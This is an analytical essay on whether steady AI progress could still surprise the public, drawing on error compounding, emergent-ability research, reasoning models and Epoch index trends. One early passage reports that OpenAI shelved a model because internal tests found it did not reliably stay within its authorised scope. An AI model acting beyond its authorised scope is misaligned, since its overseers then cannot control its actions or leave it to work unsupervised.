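Delaying a release can make the eventual surprise larger. Suppose the best models gain 15 points a year on some index. Shumer says that the best available model changes every couple of months, so the public would see steps of about 2.5 points, and few people outside the field would notice them. If every leading company held its models back for a year and one of them then released its best, the public would see a 15-point jump. People would probably think that progress had suddenly sped up, even though its pace inside the companies had not changed.

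A company that holds back its models can cause a large public jump only if it is far ahead of its rivals or they hold back too. If a rival is four months behind and keeps releasing as usual, the public gets the same abilities four months after the leader has them, and the jump shrinks to about 5 points.

Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI therefore had a newer model than the public could use, as the adaptation argument requires, but the reason for the decision counts against that argument. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, so its makers did not trust it to work without close supervision. If a very capable AI system still cannot be left to work alone, the step from assistant to independent worker has not happened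 yet, even inside the laboratory.

Withholding a model can also prevent surprise. DeepMind did not release its chatbot Sparrow in 2022, and few people outside the field heard of it. If a company first gives a small group of testers access, they publish their impressions, and the public has months to get used to the idea. People may also learn what a model can do long before they can use it, as happened with some of AI's mathematical work in 2026. By the time everyone can use such a model, it may no longer surprise them. The largest surprise would come from an ability that developed with little publicity and then became available to everyone on the same day, roughly as happened with ChatGPT.

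The gap between free and paid versions has a similar effect on a smaller scale. If Shumer is right that free users are more than a year behind, then each person who starts paying sees over a year of progress at once. But people switch at different times, so millions of them could be surprised over two years, and opinion would change a lot without a moment like December 2022. A company could surprise everyone at the same time by making its best agent free, but this would be expensive because an agent that works for hours uses far more computing power than a chat reply.

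### When nobody has to check

The fourth step in the adaptation argument is that AI does a different kind of job once people stop supervising it. An assistant that is twice as fast still takes up its owner's attention, because somebody has to read its output. An agent that needs no checking takes up almost none, so one person could run twenty, or start one on a problem nobody had time for. Shumer's four hours away from the computer are a small example.

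AI may go from assistant to independent researcher faster than its underlying abilities improve, because small errors multiply over a long task. An older interview with Sidor, which TubeGraph summarises, gives this compounding of errors as the reason OpenAI couldn't yet build the "automatic scientist" it had in mind.

The change might still be slow for users, though. In the April 2026 interview, Pachocki expected people to move gradually to vaguer instructions and less checking, and he thought models that could work alone for a couple of days were not far off. Someone who goes from checking every ten minutes to every hour, and then to once a day, may never be surprised. Surprise is most likely for people who skip the stages in between, such as someone who last used AI to rewrite a cover letter.

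How soon people can stop checking AI's work also depends on how much harm a mistake can do. If an agent builds a bad app, Shumer has lost an afternoon, but a lawyer who files a bad contract may lose a client or a licence. Shumer expects AI to be slower to displace roles in which someone has to sign off and take legal responsibility. In those jobs, people would keep supervising the system after it no longer needed supervision, so the public would still see it as an assistant.

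Early attempts to automate research still needed a good deal of checking. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* reports that *The AI Scientist*, a system that takes a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper, produced a workshop paper that passed peer review. Reviewers accepted only one of its three submissions, and workshops are far easier to get into than main conferences (70 percent of submissions against 32 percent in the paper's example). The system's faults included underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations and invented citations. The researchers add that machine-learning systems often go from barely working to surprisingly good in a few years, which is a fair reading of the field's history. This may explain part of the surprise, since people see a clumsy first version, reasonably dismiss it, and don't look again. But many clumsy first versions never improve,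 and those get little attention.

### Who could judge a discovery?

The last step, from original work to public surprise, is the weakest because very few people can judge a research result, whereas anyone could judge a reply from ChatGPT.

AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, suggests that a milestone can matter to researchers without impressing the public. Years ago, when people asked Pachocki how he would know that AI was close, he named a gold medal at a mathematics or programming olympiad. AI reached gold-medal level at the IMO in 2025. On OpenAI's podcast that August, one of the participants recalled excitedly telling a colleague about progress on the IMO, only for her to ask what the IMO was. If someone working at OpenAI didn't recognize the contest, the result was unlikely to amaze the public. Pachocki's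 interviewer said in April 2026 that companies feel the effect of coding tools directly, but most people have no intuitive feel for a breakthrough in mathematics.

Experts may disagree about whether an AI has made a discovery. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) argues that producing a correct new result isn't especially hard, since a chain of well-known facts will often yield one. Finding an interesting and important result is harder. People disagree about what counts as useful or even novel, and an AI can't settle that by proving its theorem is true. While specialists disagree, the public will probably wait for them to resolve the question.

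This objection is weaker for discoveries that turn into things people can use. A patient doesn't need to understand a new drug to be astonished that it works, and a shopkeeper can tell whether a stock-control program an agent built overnight gets the numbers right. Software could produce such a surprise within two years, because people can try it on the day it is finished. A new drug takes years of trials to reach patients, and by then news reports may mention AI's role in discovering it only briefly.

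Insiders are not good at guessing what will catch the public's attention either. Pachocki said in April 2026 that he had once expected video generation, rather than text, to be the first kind of AI to take off.

People may also have become harder to impress. The host of OpenAI's podcast complained that if six weeks pass without a broken benchmark, people declare that AI has hit a wall. This kind of adaptation works against the argument, because people who are used to the pace of progress would treat an AI researcher as just another advance. But most of these people follow AI closely, and the adaptation argument is about everyone else.

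### Slow adoption at work

Most people's contact with an AI that works alone would come through their jobs, and businesses have been slow to adopt AI of any kind. In answers to the same Census question, about 18 percent of US firms reported using AI in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026 (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*; Alex Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will be about 30 percent at the end of 2027 and 36 percent at the end of 2028. New technologies often spread faster after a slow start, so these projections may be too low, but even at double that rate, about half of firms would still not be using AI at the end of 2028.

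These figures count firms, many of them very small, so the share of workers who use AI may be quite different. They also don't distinguish a company that drafts emails with a chatbot from one that gives agents whole projects.

Slow adoption means that more people can still be surprised. A worker whose employer has never used AI knows it mainly from a phone, and the gap between that experience and the best agents widens every month. But slow adoption also spreads the surprise over a longer period. Shumer had compared AI to Covid, but Pavón argues that AI, unlike a virus, has to get through purchasing departments, liability rules and the inertia of large organisations. Shumer partly agrees, writing that the ability may arrive in 2026 but its effects will take time to work through the economy.

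If he is right about the order, programmers were surprised first, and other professions will follow as tools and rules allow. An accountant might be shocked in 2027 and a hospital administrator in 2029. Each could be as surprised as people were by ChatGPT without the rest of the country noticing. ChatGPT spread across professions at the same time because people could try it at home, without waiting for their employers, and tell each other about it. To reach everyone at once, the next surprise would also need a way to spread outside the workplace.

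## How can steady improvement produce a sudden new ability?

AI can improve at a steady pace and still go from useless to useful at a particular job within a year or two. Small errors multiply over a long task, so a modest gain in accuracy can decide whether the whole task succeeds. A test or a user may also count only complete success. A new training method can get models to start using abilities they already have. Someone who tracks the right figures could predict some of these changes, but not all.

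### Small errors over a long task

Suppose that a task has n steps, that each step succeeds with probability p, and that one mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the whole task is then

$$P = p^n$$

The table applies this formula to a task of 200 steps as the error rate per step falls by half, and half again.

| Error rate per step | Chance of completing a 200-step task | Length of task completed half the time |
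|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.03% | 17 steps |
| 2% | 2% | 34 steps |
| 1% | 13% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 37% | 138 steps |
| 0.25% | 61% | 277 steps |

The error rate halves at every row, so the pace of improvement is constant. A person who tried the 200-step task with the first two systems would probably have given up on it, but two halvings later, a system completes it more than a third of the time. Accuracy on a single step rises only from 96 percent to 99.75 percent over the whole table.

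The last column uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If s is the success rate a user wants, the longest task that meets it has about

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. This length roughly doubles each time the error rate halves, so a chart of task lengths would show no jump, while a chart of success on the 200-step task would show a steep one. When METR first reported its time horizons in 2025, they were doubling about every seven months. At that rate, success on the 200-step task would rise from 2 percent to 61 percent in 21 months, and faster doubling would shorten the wait in proportion.

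The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, that errors are independent and that the system never corrects them. To see how real models behave, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needed almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

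Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning models did not.

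Errors that lead to more errors can make long tasks harder than the simple formula suggests. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 attempts at tasks by ten models, a Qwen3 model completed 75.8 percent of short tasks. By the formula, it should have completed about 33 percent of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22 percent. The average for all ten models fell less than the formula predicts, from 76 percent on short tasks to about 50 percent on long ones, compared with a predicted 34 percent (0.76 to the fourth power). *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats the formula as a useful starting assumption that nobody has confirmed as a law. It adds that long runs tend either to go well or to derail completely, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

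### What changes when a model can repair its mistakes

The assumption that every mistake is fatal is too pessimistic for a system that checks its work. If a model makes an error with probability e at each step and repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do harm, the chance of completing the task becomes

$$P = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

With an error rate of 1 percent per step and no repairs, the model completes the 200-step task 13 percent of the time, as before. If it catches and repairs half of its errors, it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and if it repairs nine in ten, it succeeds 82 percent of the time. It still makes errors at the same rate before repairs, so its score on a benchmark of short questions, which give it no time to check its work, might hardly change.

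*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a more detailed model, in which an error first contaminates the work and only later causes it to fail. In this model too, success over a long run depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs its errors. Agents seem to have plenty of room to improve at this. In 2,518 runs that the paper discusses, they often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. Task difficulty could explain part of this, because hard tasks both cause mistakes and make them difficult to fix.

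The ability to correct its own mistakes is especially important for a model moving from assistant to independent researcher. People now do much of the checking, so a model that learned to check its own work would both become more reliable and need less supervision.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. The agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps, and it fitted METR's early data well.

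Ord later changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his newer view that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". An agent that hasn't failed in the first hour would then be less likely to fail in the second. But Zhao shows that METR's curves can't establish this, because they combine many different tasks. Suppose an agent fails quickly on half of its tasks and hardly ever on the rest. Almost all its successes on long tasks will be on tasks it rarely fails, so its average failure rate will seem to decline with length even if the rate is constant within every task.

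Running the same task several times can help distinguish the two explanations. Zhao finds no clear evidence of a declining failure rate for any model in METR's repeated runs. For five leading models in an older version of the data, the runs suggest a rising failure rate. These results depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in the newer version they also depend on how METR obtained the human times.

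A mixture of easy and hard tasks also makes progress look less sudden, because the agent already succeeds at some tasks before an improvement and still fails at others after it. In METR's curves, success falls more gradually with task length than it does under the compounding formula. With Zhao's illustrative slope, cutting the error rate from 2 percent to 0.25 percent would raise average success on 200-step tasks from about 20 percent to 56 percent, instead of from 2 percent to 61 percent.

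The compounding formula therefore probably exaggerates how suddenly AI will become able to do long work in general. It may still describe some kinds of work quite well, such as porting a program from one language to another. If AI crosses the threshold for different jobs at different times, a benchmark that averages over them will rise smoothly while the people who do each job see a jump.

### When the measure creates the jump

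Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether larger language models gain abilities abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) plotted test scores from several families of models against the computation used in training. It called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

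One example is a test of simple arithmetic, mostly adding and subtracting three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> computer operations, and then scored well above zero. Another test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same general design and about eight times as much computation. One model's failure is therefore a poor guide to what a larger model of the same kind will do.

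Wei and colleagues also measured how much probability the models gave to the right answer on six of the tasks. Small models were improving on this measure even while their test scores stayed close to zero or to chance.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo built a general explanation on this kind of evidence in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits and a test gives a point only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time earns the point about 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent accuracy per digit it earns the point 33 percent of the time, and at 95 percent it earns it 77 percent of the time. The probabilities compound as they do in the 200-step task. A test that counted wrong digits would show a steady decline in the average number per answer, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

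The team tested this explanation in several ways:

- They gave arithmetic problems to four models of the GPT-3 family. The apparent jump disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored slightly above chance on whole answers.
- They reviewed the abilities that others had called emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent of the cases appeared under just two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave a point only if the model ranked the right option first.
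- They rescored Google's LaMDA models on some of these tasks with the Brier score, which gives credit for putting more probability on the right answer, and the jumps vanished.
- They created new jumps in image-processing networks, which nobody had thought of as having emergent abilities, by counting a reconstructed image as a success only if its error fell below a cutoff.

These results show that a scoring rule can produce a jump and probably produced many of the published ones, but not that every jump has this cause. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against reading their paper as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

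### Thresholds that survive a smoother score

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues looked for jumps in test performance that would remain under a different scoring method. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then compared each model's pretraining loss (its prediction error, as measured by log-perplexity) with its scores on 12 tests.

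On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four (two collections of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores climbed gradually. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores, so loss predicted the change better than size did.

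The threshold remained when Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions by the probability the model gave the correct option. It also remained under the Brier score, where lower is better, once they accounted for the score that guessing earns. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option averages 1.5, and one that spreads its probability equally gets 0.75. The second score is better, but neither model has learned anything about the questions. The team suspects that some of the smooth curves in the earlier paper show this kind of improvement.

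Their evidence is good, but it has limits. They applied the smoother scores only to the exam questions, so the scoring could still explain the threshold on the word problems. Scores also went from flat to slowly rising rather than leaping. The 2.2 figure depends on their text and how they divided it into tokens, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's loss thresholds of November 2026. They also say that larger models won't necessarily bring new tipping points.

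Later work mostly falls between the two positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on what happens inside these models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point in training. A pass mark can't easily explain those changes, although the models were far smaller than any people use.

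The most dramatic example comes from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, by Wen, Wu and colleagues, which tested saved copies of models from different points in pretraining. In one test, the model sees three solved sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, and then has to work out 68 − 60. It answers 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the subtraction. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3, an openly published model, scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion.

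Wen and colleagues also measured the probabilities of the two answers, to rule out an effect of the scoring method. The same models improved smoothly on ten ordinary tests. Wen and colleagues think that simple habits, such as continuing a pattern, compete with more general methods for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text determines which the model uses. Larger models showed the same behaviour on harder tasks.

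These changes go in both directions, so they aren't a lasting new ability, but they suggest that luck affects what a finished model can do. After further training on mathematics, a copy of OLMo3 saved at 4.5 trillion tokens did much better on non-mathematical reasoning than one saved at 4.9 trillion. A developer who watched only the loss and the usual benchmarks would not have known that the earlier copy was the better one to build on.

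### How well can researchers predict scores?

If scores depend smoothly on computation, developers should be able to predict them. A team at Apple tried this in December 2025. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, report 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, which they scored on 12 benchmarks. They found that accuracy Q, adjusted for guessing, follows a simple rule as training computation C grows:

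$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

The constants A and α differ between benchmarks. Whenever computation grows enough to halve the right-hand side, accuracy rises to its square root. A model that scores 10 percent would next score 32 percent, then 56, then 75. The same equation produces both the steep middle of the curve and the flattening near the top.

The team fitted the rule to smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The predictions were off by about two percentage points on average and, at worst, by 5.6 points, on mathematical word problems. OpenAI had extrapolated much further for GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the company predicted the model's average result on a coding test from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computation, although some individual problems did not follow the trend.

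But the Apple team left out any run that scored less than five points above chance, because such low scores were too noisy. Their rule therefore predicts how quickly a score will rise once it has started rising. It is little help in predicting when a new ability will appear, because that happens when a score stuck at chance starts to rise.

### A new method that releases a capability overhang

The same model can also become much more capable when someone finds a better way to use or train it. Reasoning models are the best recent example. They grew out of chain-of-thought prompting, a simple change in which the user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, or shows it how.

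Writing the steps down helps because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Without intermediate steps, the model can't solve a problem that needs more sequential steps than the network can perform at once. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue from there. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, compares this to multiplying two five-digit numbers, which most people can do with a notepad but not in their heads.

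In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, the technique improved scores on mathematical word problems only for models trained with about 10<sup>23</sup> operations or more. A researcher who tried it on a smaller model would have concluded that it didn't work, but it would have started working after a few years of ordinary scaling.

Reasoning models learn to produce such steps through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. McGrew explains that imitation was not enough because people publish their conclusions but rarely the thinking that led to them. With little to copy, the model had to learn through trial and error what kind of thinking worked.

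Reinforcement learning also has a threshold. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts will include a success only about 0.1 percent of the time, so training usually has nothing to reinforce. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 63 percent. A benchmark would show both models at zero. Pretraining could therefore raise a model's success rate a thousandfold without anyone noticing, until reinforcement learning suddenly began to work. Developers can soften this threshold by starting with easier problems, so the real change is probably less abrupt than in this example.

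Once the method works, the gains can be large. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues asked models to do many additions in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 could not do four without writing out its steps. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, did more than 100, and GPT-5 with reasoning did more than 2,100. Reasoning models were also not thrown off by their earlier mistakes, so the new method improved the accuracy that compounds over long tasks. Adding numbers is a toy problem, though, and a 25-fold gain on it can accompany a much more ordinary gain on a broad index such as the ECI.

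McGrew argues that a new technique often comes with computation, data and efficiency gains that nobody has used yet. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, could not use tools such as web search while it was thinking. OpenAI knew during training that it wanted this feature but needed time to build it, and o3 had it about six months later. Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic produced their own reasoning models within months. Developers usually have to wait years for a new data centre before they can do a larger pretraining run, but they could improve reasoning on the hardware they already had.

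An overhang is temporary, however. In 2025, McGrew expected progress in reasoning to slow as developers used up the obvious improvements. The mathematics results of 2026 suggest that the method still had room to improve, although larger models may explain part of the gains. If he turns out to be right, a new method causes a trend break, or a few unusually fast years, and then progress returns to roughly its old pace.

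### What could forecasters see in advance?

Compounding is the easiest of these changes to forecast. A developer can estimate when a model will manage a 200-step task by testing it on a 20-step version. At an error rate of 4 percent per step, a model would complete the shorter version about 44 percent of the time, which is easy to measure. Raising 44 percent to the tenth power gives the 0.03 percent chance of completing the full task. If the error rate has been halving every seven months, the developer can extend that trend to calculate the rest of the table.

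The forecast can still be wrong. Twenty steps from the middle of a project may not test whether a model can plan the whole project, and if the model starts repairing its errors more often, the ability would arrive sooner than forecast. Forecasters also need enough attempts to detect low success rates. A hundred attempts at the 200-step task would produce about two successes at an error rate of 2 percent but almost certainly none at 4 percent, and forecasters can't tell from zero successes how close a model is to succeeding.

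Researchers can predict jumps that come from a scoring rule if they keep a smoother score alongside the strict one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends this. It also suggests separating easy questions from hard ones and looking for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump. A real threshold like the one Du and colleagues found is harder to predict, because on the exam questions even the smoother scores were no better than guessing until the loss had fallen far enough.

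New methods are the hardest to forecast from outside. No trend line in 2023 included reasoning models. According to McGrew, OpenAI had been developing the idea since 2021, about three years before it released o1-preview, so the advance looked sudden to everyone except the few people who knew it was coming. Chain-of-thought prompting was a public clue from 2022, but many promising ideas from that time led nowhere, and the right one is much easier to pick out afterwards.

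McGrew expects that people looking back from 2035 will see no further method as fundamental as transformers, large-scale pretraining and reasoning. This is one researcher's guess, and he calls it controversial. If he is right, a jump by the end of 2028 would have to come from more reliable work on long tasks or from further refinements of reasoning.

### Why a jump in the score can still matter

A jump can matter even if a smoother score removes it, because people often need the whole result. A mathematical proof with one false step out of 200 is invalid, and a program that crashes on start-up is useless to a customer even if 99.5 percent of its lines are correct. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best measure may depend on what people want, and that they know of no study of whether human judgement also has thresholds.

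When a system becomes useful also depends on how much effort it takes to check its work. If a lawyer has to read every draft, a model that gets one contract in 57 right (rounded to 2 percent in the table) is worse than no model. At 61 percent, the lawyer would need fewer than two drafts on average to get a good one, but would still have to find out which one it was.

Computers can check some mathematical proofs and computer programs automatically, so a model can make many attempts and keep any that succeed. Suppose it makes 100 independent attempts at the 200-step task. At an error rate of 4 percent per step, the chance of at least one success is about 3 percent. At 2 percent, it is about 83 percent. Halving the error rate makes the task feasible, though a person who relied on one attempt would still notice little improvement.

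Extra attempts help less than this calculation implies, because a model that fails at a task once often fails every time. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent. Even so, AI should become useful at a higher error rate where a computer can check the work than where a person has to.

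## Has AI progress since 2022 come in jumps or followed a trend?

Broad measures of AI have mostly followed a trend since 2022, though the trend became steeper in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models came out. But scores on some individual tests have risen from almost zero to high within months. Earlier technologies give a rough idea of how unusual large jumps are.

### Large jumps in earlier technologies

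AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 trends from 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. The researchers thought of candidates themselves, searched online and offered a bounty for suggestions. They measured each jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, and called it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly departed from it.

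The researchers found 63 events that put some measure at least ten years ahead of its trend. In 48 of them, the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to mean much. Ten events produced a robust jump of at least a century, including nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first intercontinental missile, and another five produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Neither of the two AI trends studied, chess ratings and image recognition, had a ten-year jump. AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 image recognition result is often treated as the start of modern AI, did not produce one either, although the researchers had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

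About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, but AI Impacts (2019) warns that the sample is probably heavily skewed, because the researchers looked for discontinuous technologies. A trend in the study had about 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, which gives a 0.2 percent chance over two years. Counted by new records instead of years, the rate was 1.4 percent per record. AI models have lately set about seven records a year on the ECI, which gives about 19 percent over the same two years. Neither figure is much use for AI, because the yearly rate includes thousands of years of poor data on pyramids and cathedrals, and both figures refer to jumps worth a century of progress, when even one year's worth in a single release would matter.

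The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress on one of AI Impacts' measures. But aircraft had been improving gradually. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) points out that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could already fly at about 30 miles an hour. The record liner averaged about that speed in 1909, but the aeroplane couldn't cover 1,600 miles. Gains in aircraft speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until a plane could make the crossing, and then sixteen years of gains counted at once. An AI that works quickly but makes too many mistakes to finish a week-long project is in a similar position.

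A new technology can also bring both a jump and faster progress afterward. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987, a material from a newly discovered family raised it by as much as 140 years of progress at that rate would have. AI Impacts estimates that it then rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

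Narrow measures jumped more often than broad ones. AI Impacts counted 73 jumps of ten or more years' progress in 16 measures of a single product feature, such as the height of a building, and only two in six measures that came closer to a product's whole purpose. For example, the 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable carried short messages far faster than any ship, but it was so slow per word that a ship would still have been quicker for a text of more than about 1,400 words. A single AI benchmark is usually a narrow measure, while an index like the ECI is broader. The study had only six broad measures, so the difference could partly be luck.

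### Does a crude version come first?

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argues that AI progress will probably be gradual because a slightly worse version of an invention is usually easier to make. If that version is almost as useful and many people are trying, somebody will probably build it first, even if it is slower, less reliable or more expensive. He therefore expects a slightly less capable AI to have changed the world before an extremely capable one arrives. He names nuclear weapons as the best counterexample but thinks they were special, because nuclear fuel holds vastly more energy than chemical explosives and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material.

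Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed in written discussions with Christiano and others in 2021. He objected that people can always find some graph that stayed smooth, such as a model's prediction error, but nobody knew in advance which abilities would arrive at which point on it. He therefore thought smooth graphs didn't justify the claim that abilities would arrive gradually. He also pointed to human evolution, where a fairly small difference between ape and human brains separated using sticks from landing on the Moon. Christiano answers that natural selection wasn't trying to produce scientists, whereas AI developers work on whatever looks useful, so they should find the crude versions of useful abilities that evolution passed over.

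Much of the disagreement depends on whether a slightly worse AI system is nearly as useful as a better one. A slightly worse chatbot mostly is, but a proof with one false step is useless, and an agent that needs checking every hour can't replace one that needs no checking. OpenAI's research intern looks like the crude version Christiano would expect to see before an independent researcher. Yudkowsky could still be right that the last improvement will matter far more than the ones before it.

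In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave about an 8 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16 percent. AI reached that standard in 2025. This is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, since he gave the outcome about twice the probability that Christiano did, but it doesn't show that there was a jump. Steady progress that was faster than Christiano expected would have had the same result.

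### The record on the Epoch index

On the ECI, the largest steps since GPT-4 came from OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024. The table shows the five largest steps in Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2026 and includes only models that had the top score when released.

| New record-holder | Released | Gain over previous record | Equivalent at 15 points a year | Time since previous record |
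|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 6.6 points | 5.3 months | 2.8 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 6.0 points | 4.8 months | 3.2 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 3.2 points | 2.5 months | 1.6 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2.8 points | 2.2 months | 1.4 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.5 points | 2.0 months | 1.9 months |

Epoch found that progress was slower before April 2024, at about 8.3 points a year. At that rate, the step to o1-mini equalled nearly ten months of progress, and the step to o1 nearly nine. Subtracting the time since the previous record would make both figures smaller.

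Together, however, the two models raised the record by 12.7 points in six months. At 8.3 points a year, that would have taken 18 months, so the gain came about a year early. Some of it may have been catching up, because the record had risen by only 3.8 points in the 15 months after GPT-4. If the record had risen at 8.3 points a year from GPT-4 onward, it would have reached about 141 by December 2024, when o1 scored 142.7, so o1 was less than three months early on that baseline. If the old rate was 6 points a year, Epoch's estimate for models without reasoning, o1 was about a year early. The data don't show which baseline is right, so reasoning models were either a modest or a substantial break from the trend.

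A larger step may have come before ChatGPT. In an extended version of the index, Epoch AI gives GPT-3.5, which it dates to March 2022, a score of 118.6. That is almost 9 points above the previous record, set less than seven weeks earlier by a Microsoft and Nvidia model. However, models from that period took few of the same tests, and the margins of error are wider than the gap between the two scores. If the step was real, it came eight months before the public noticed, when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. That launch didn't set a record on the index, and the next model to do so after GPT-3.5 was GPT-4, in March 2023.

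Progress has been very regular since September 2024. Epoch fits a straight line, rising 14 points a year, to the 13 models that set records between then and June 2026. None of them scored more than about 2.2 points above or below the line, which is about eight weeks of progress and less than the margin of error on many of the scores.

AI models also now hold the lead for less time. GPT-4 held the record for roughly a year, while the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the record has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with each model holding it for a median of about seven weeks. These frequent changes mean that rivals soon overtake most advances and that improvement reaches the public in small steps. They don't by themselves mean that progress is faster, because more companies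 now release more models.

### The speed-up of 2024

The trend since September 2024 is much steeper than the one before it. Epoch tested 5,000 possible dates for the change in slope, and 8 April 2024 fitted best. The rate was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, a line with one change in slope fitted better than a straight line in 80 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the statistical criterion. The size and date of the change are much less certain. Progress could have sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1, at any time from March 2023 to August 2024.

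Reasoning models could have caused the bend even though it is dated to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first ones. The method may date the bend too early. It requires the two lines to meet at the bend, so it can't represent a sudden jump. When a measure jumps and then climbs faster, the fitted lines will tend to bend before the jump. Epoch's more recent analysis fits separate lines for models with and without reasoning, and the two cross in about February 2024 if the reasoning line is extended backwards.

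When o1-mini came out in September 2024, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the other line, a step equal to about nine months' progress at the old rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures and tested how well each predicted results not used to fit it. It found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests). Across these three, a curve with a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as fast as before did best. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the jump is less certain than the speed-up.

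The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which might be too little to detect a change. The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

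The three measures also aren't independent evidence. They test overlapping skills, and people design new tests around what current models can nearly do. If test designers changed their approach in 2024, the trends in several measures could shift at the same time. This seems unlikely to explain a doubling, but it could exaggerate one.

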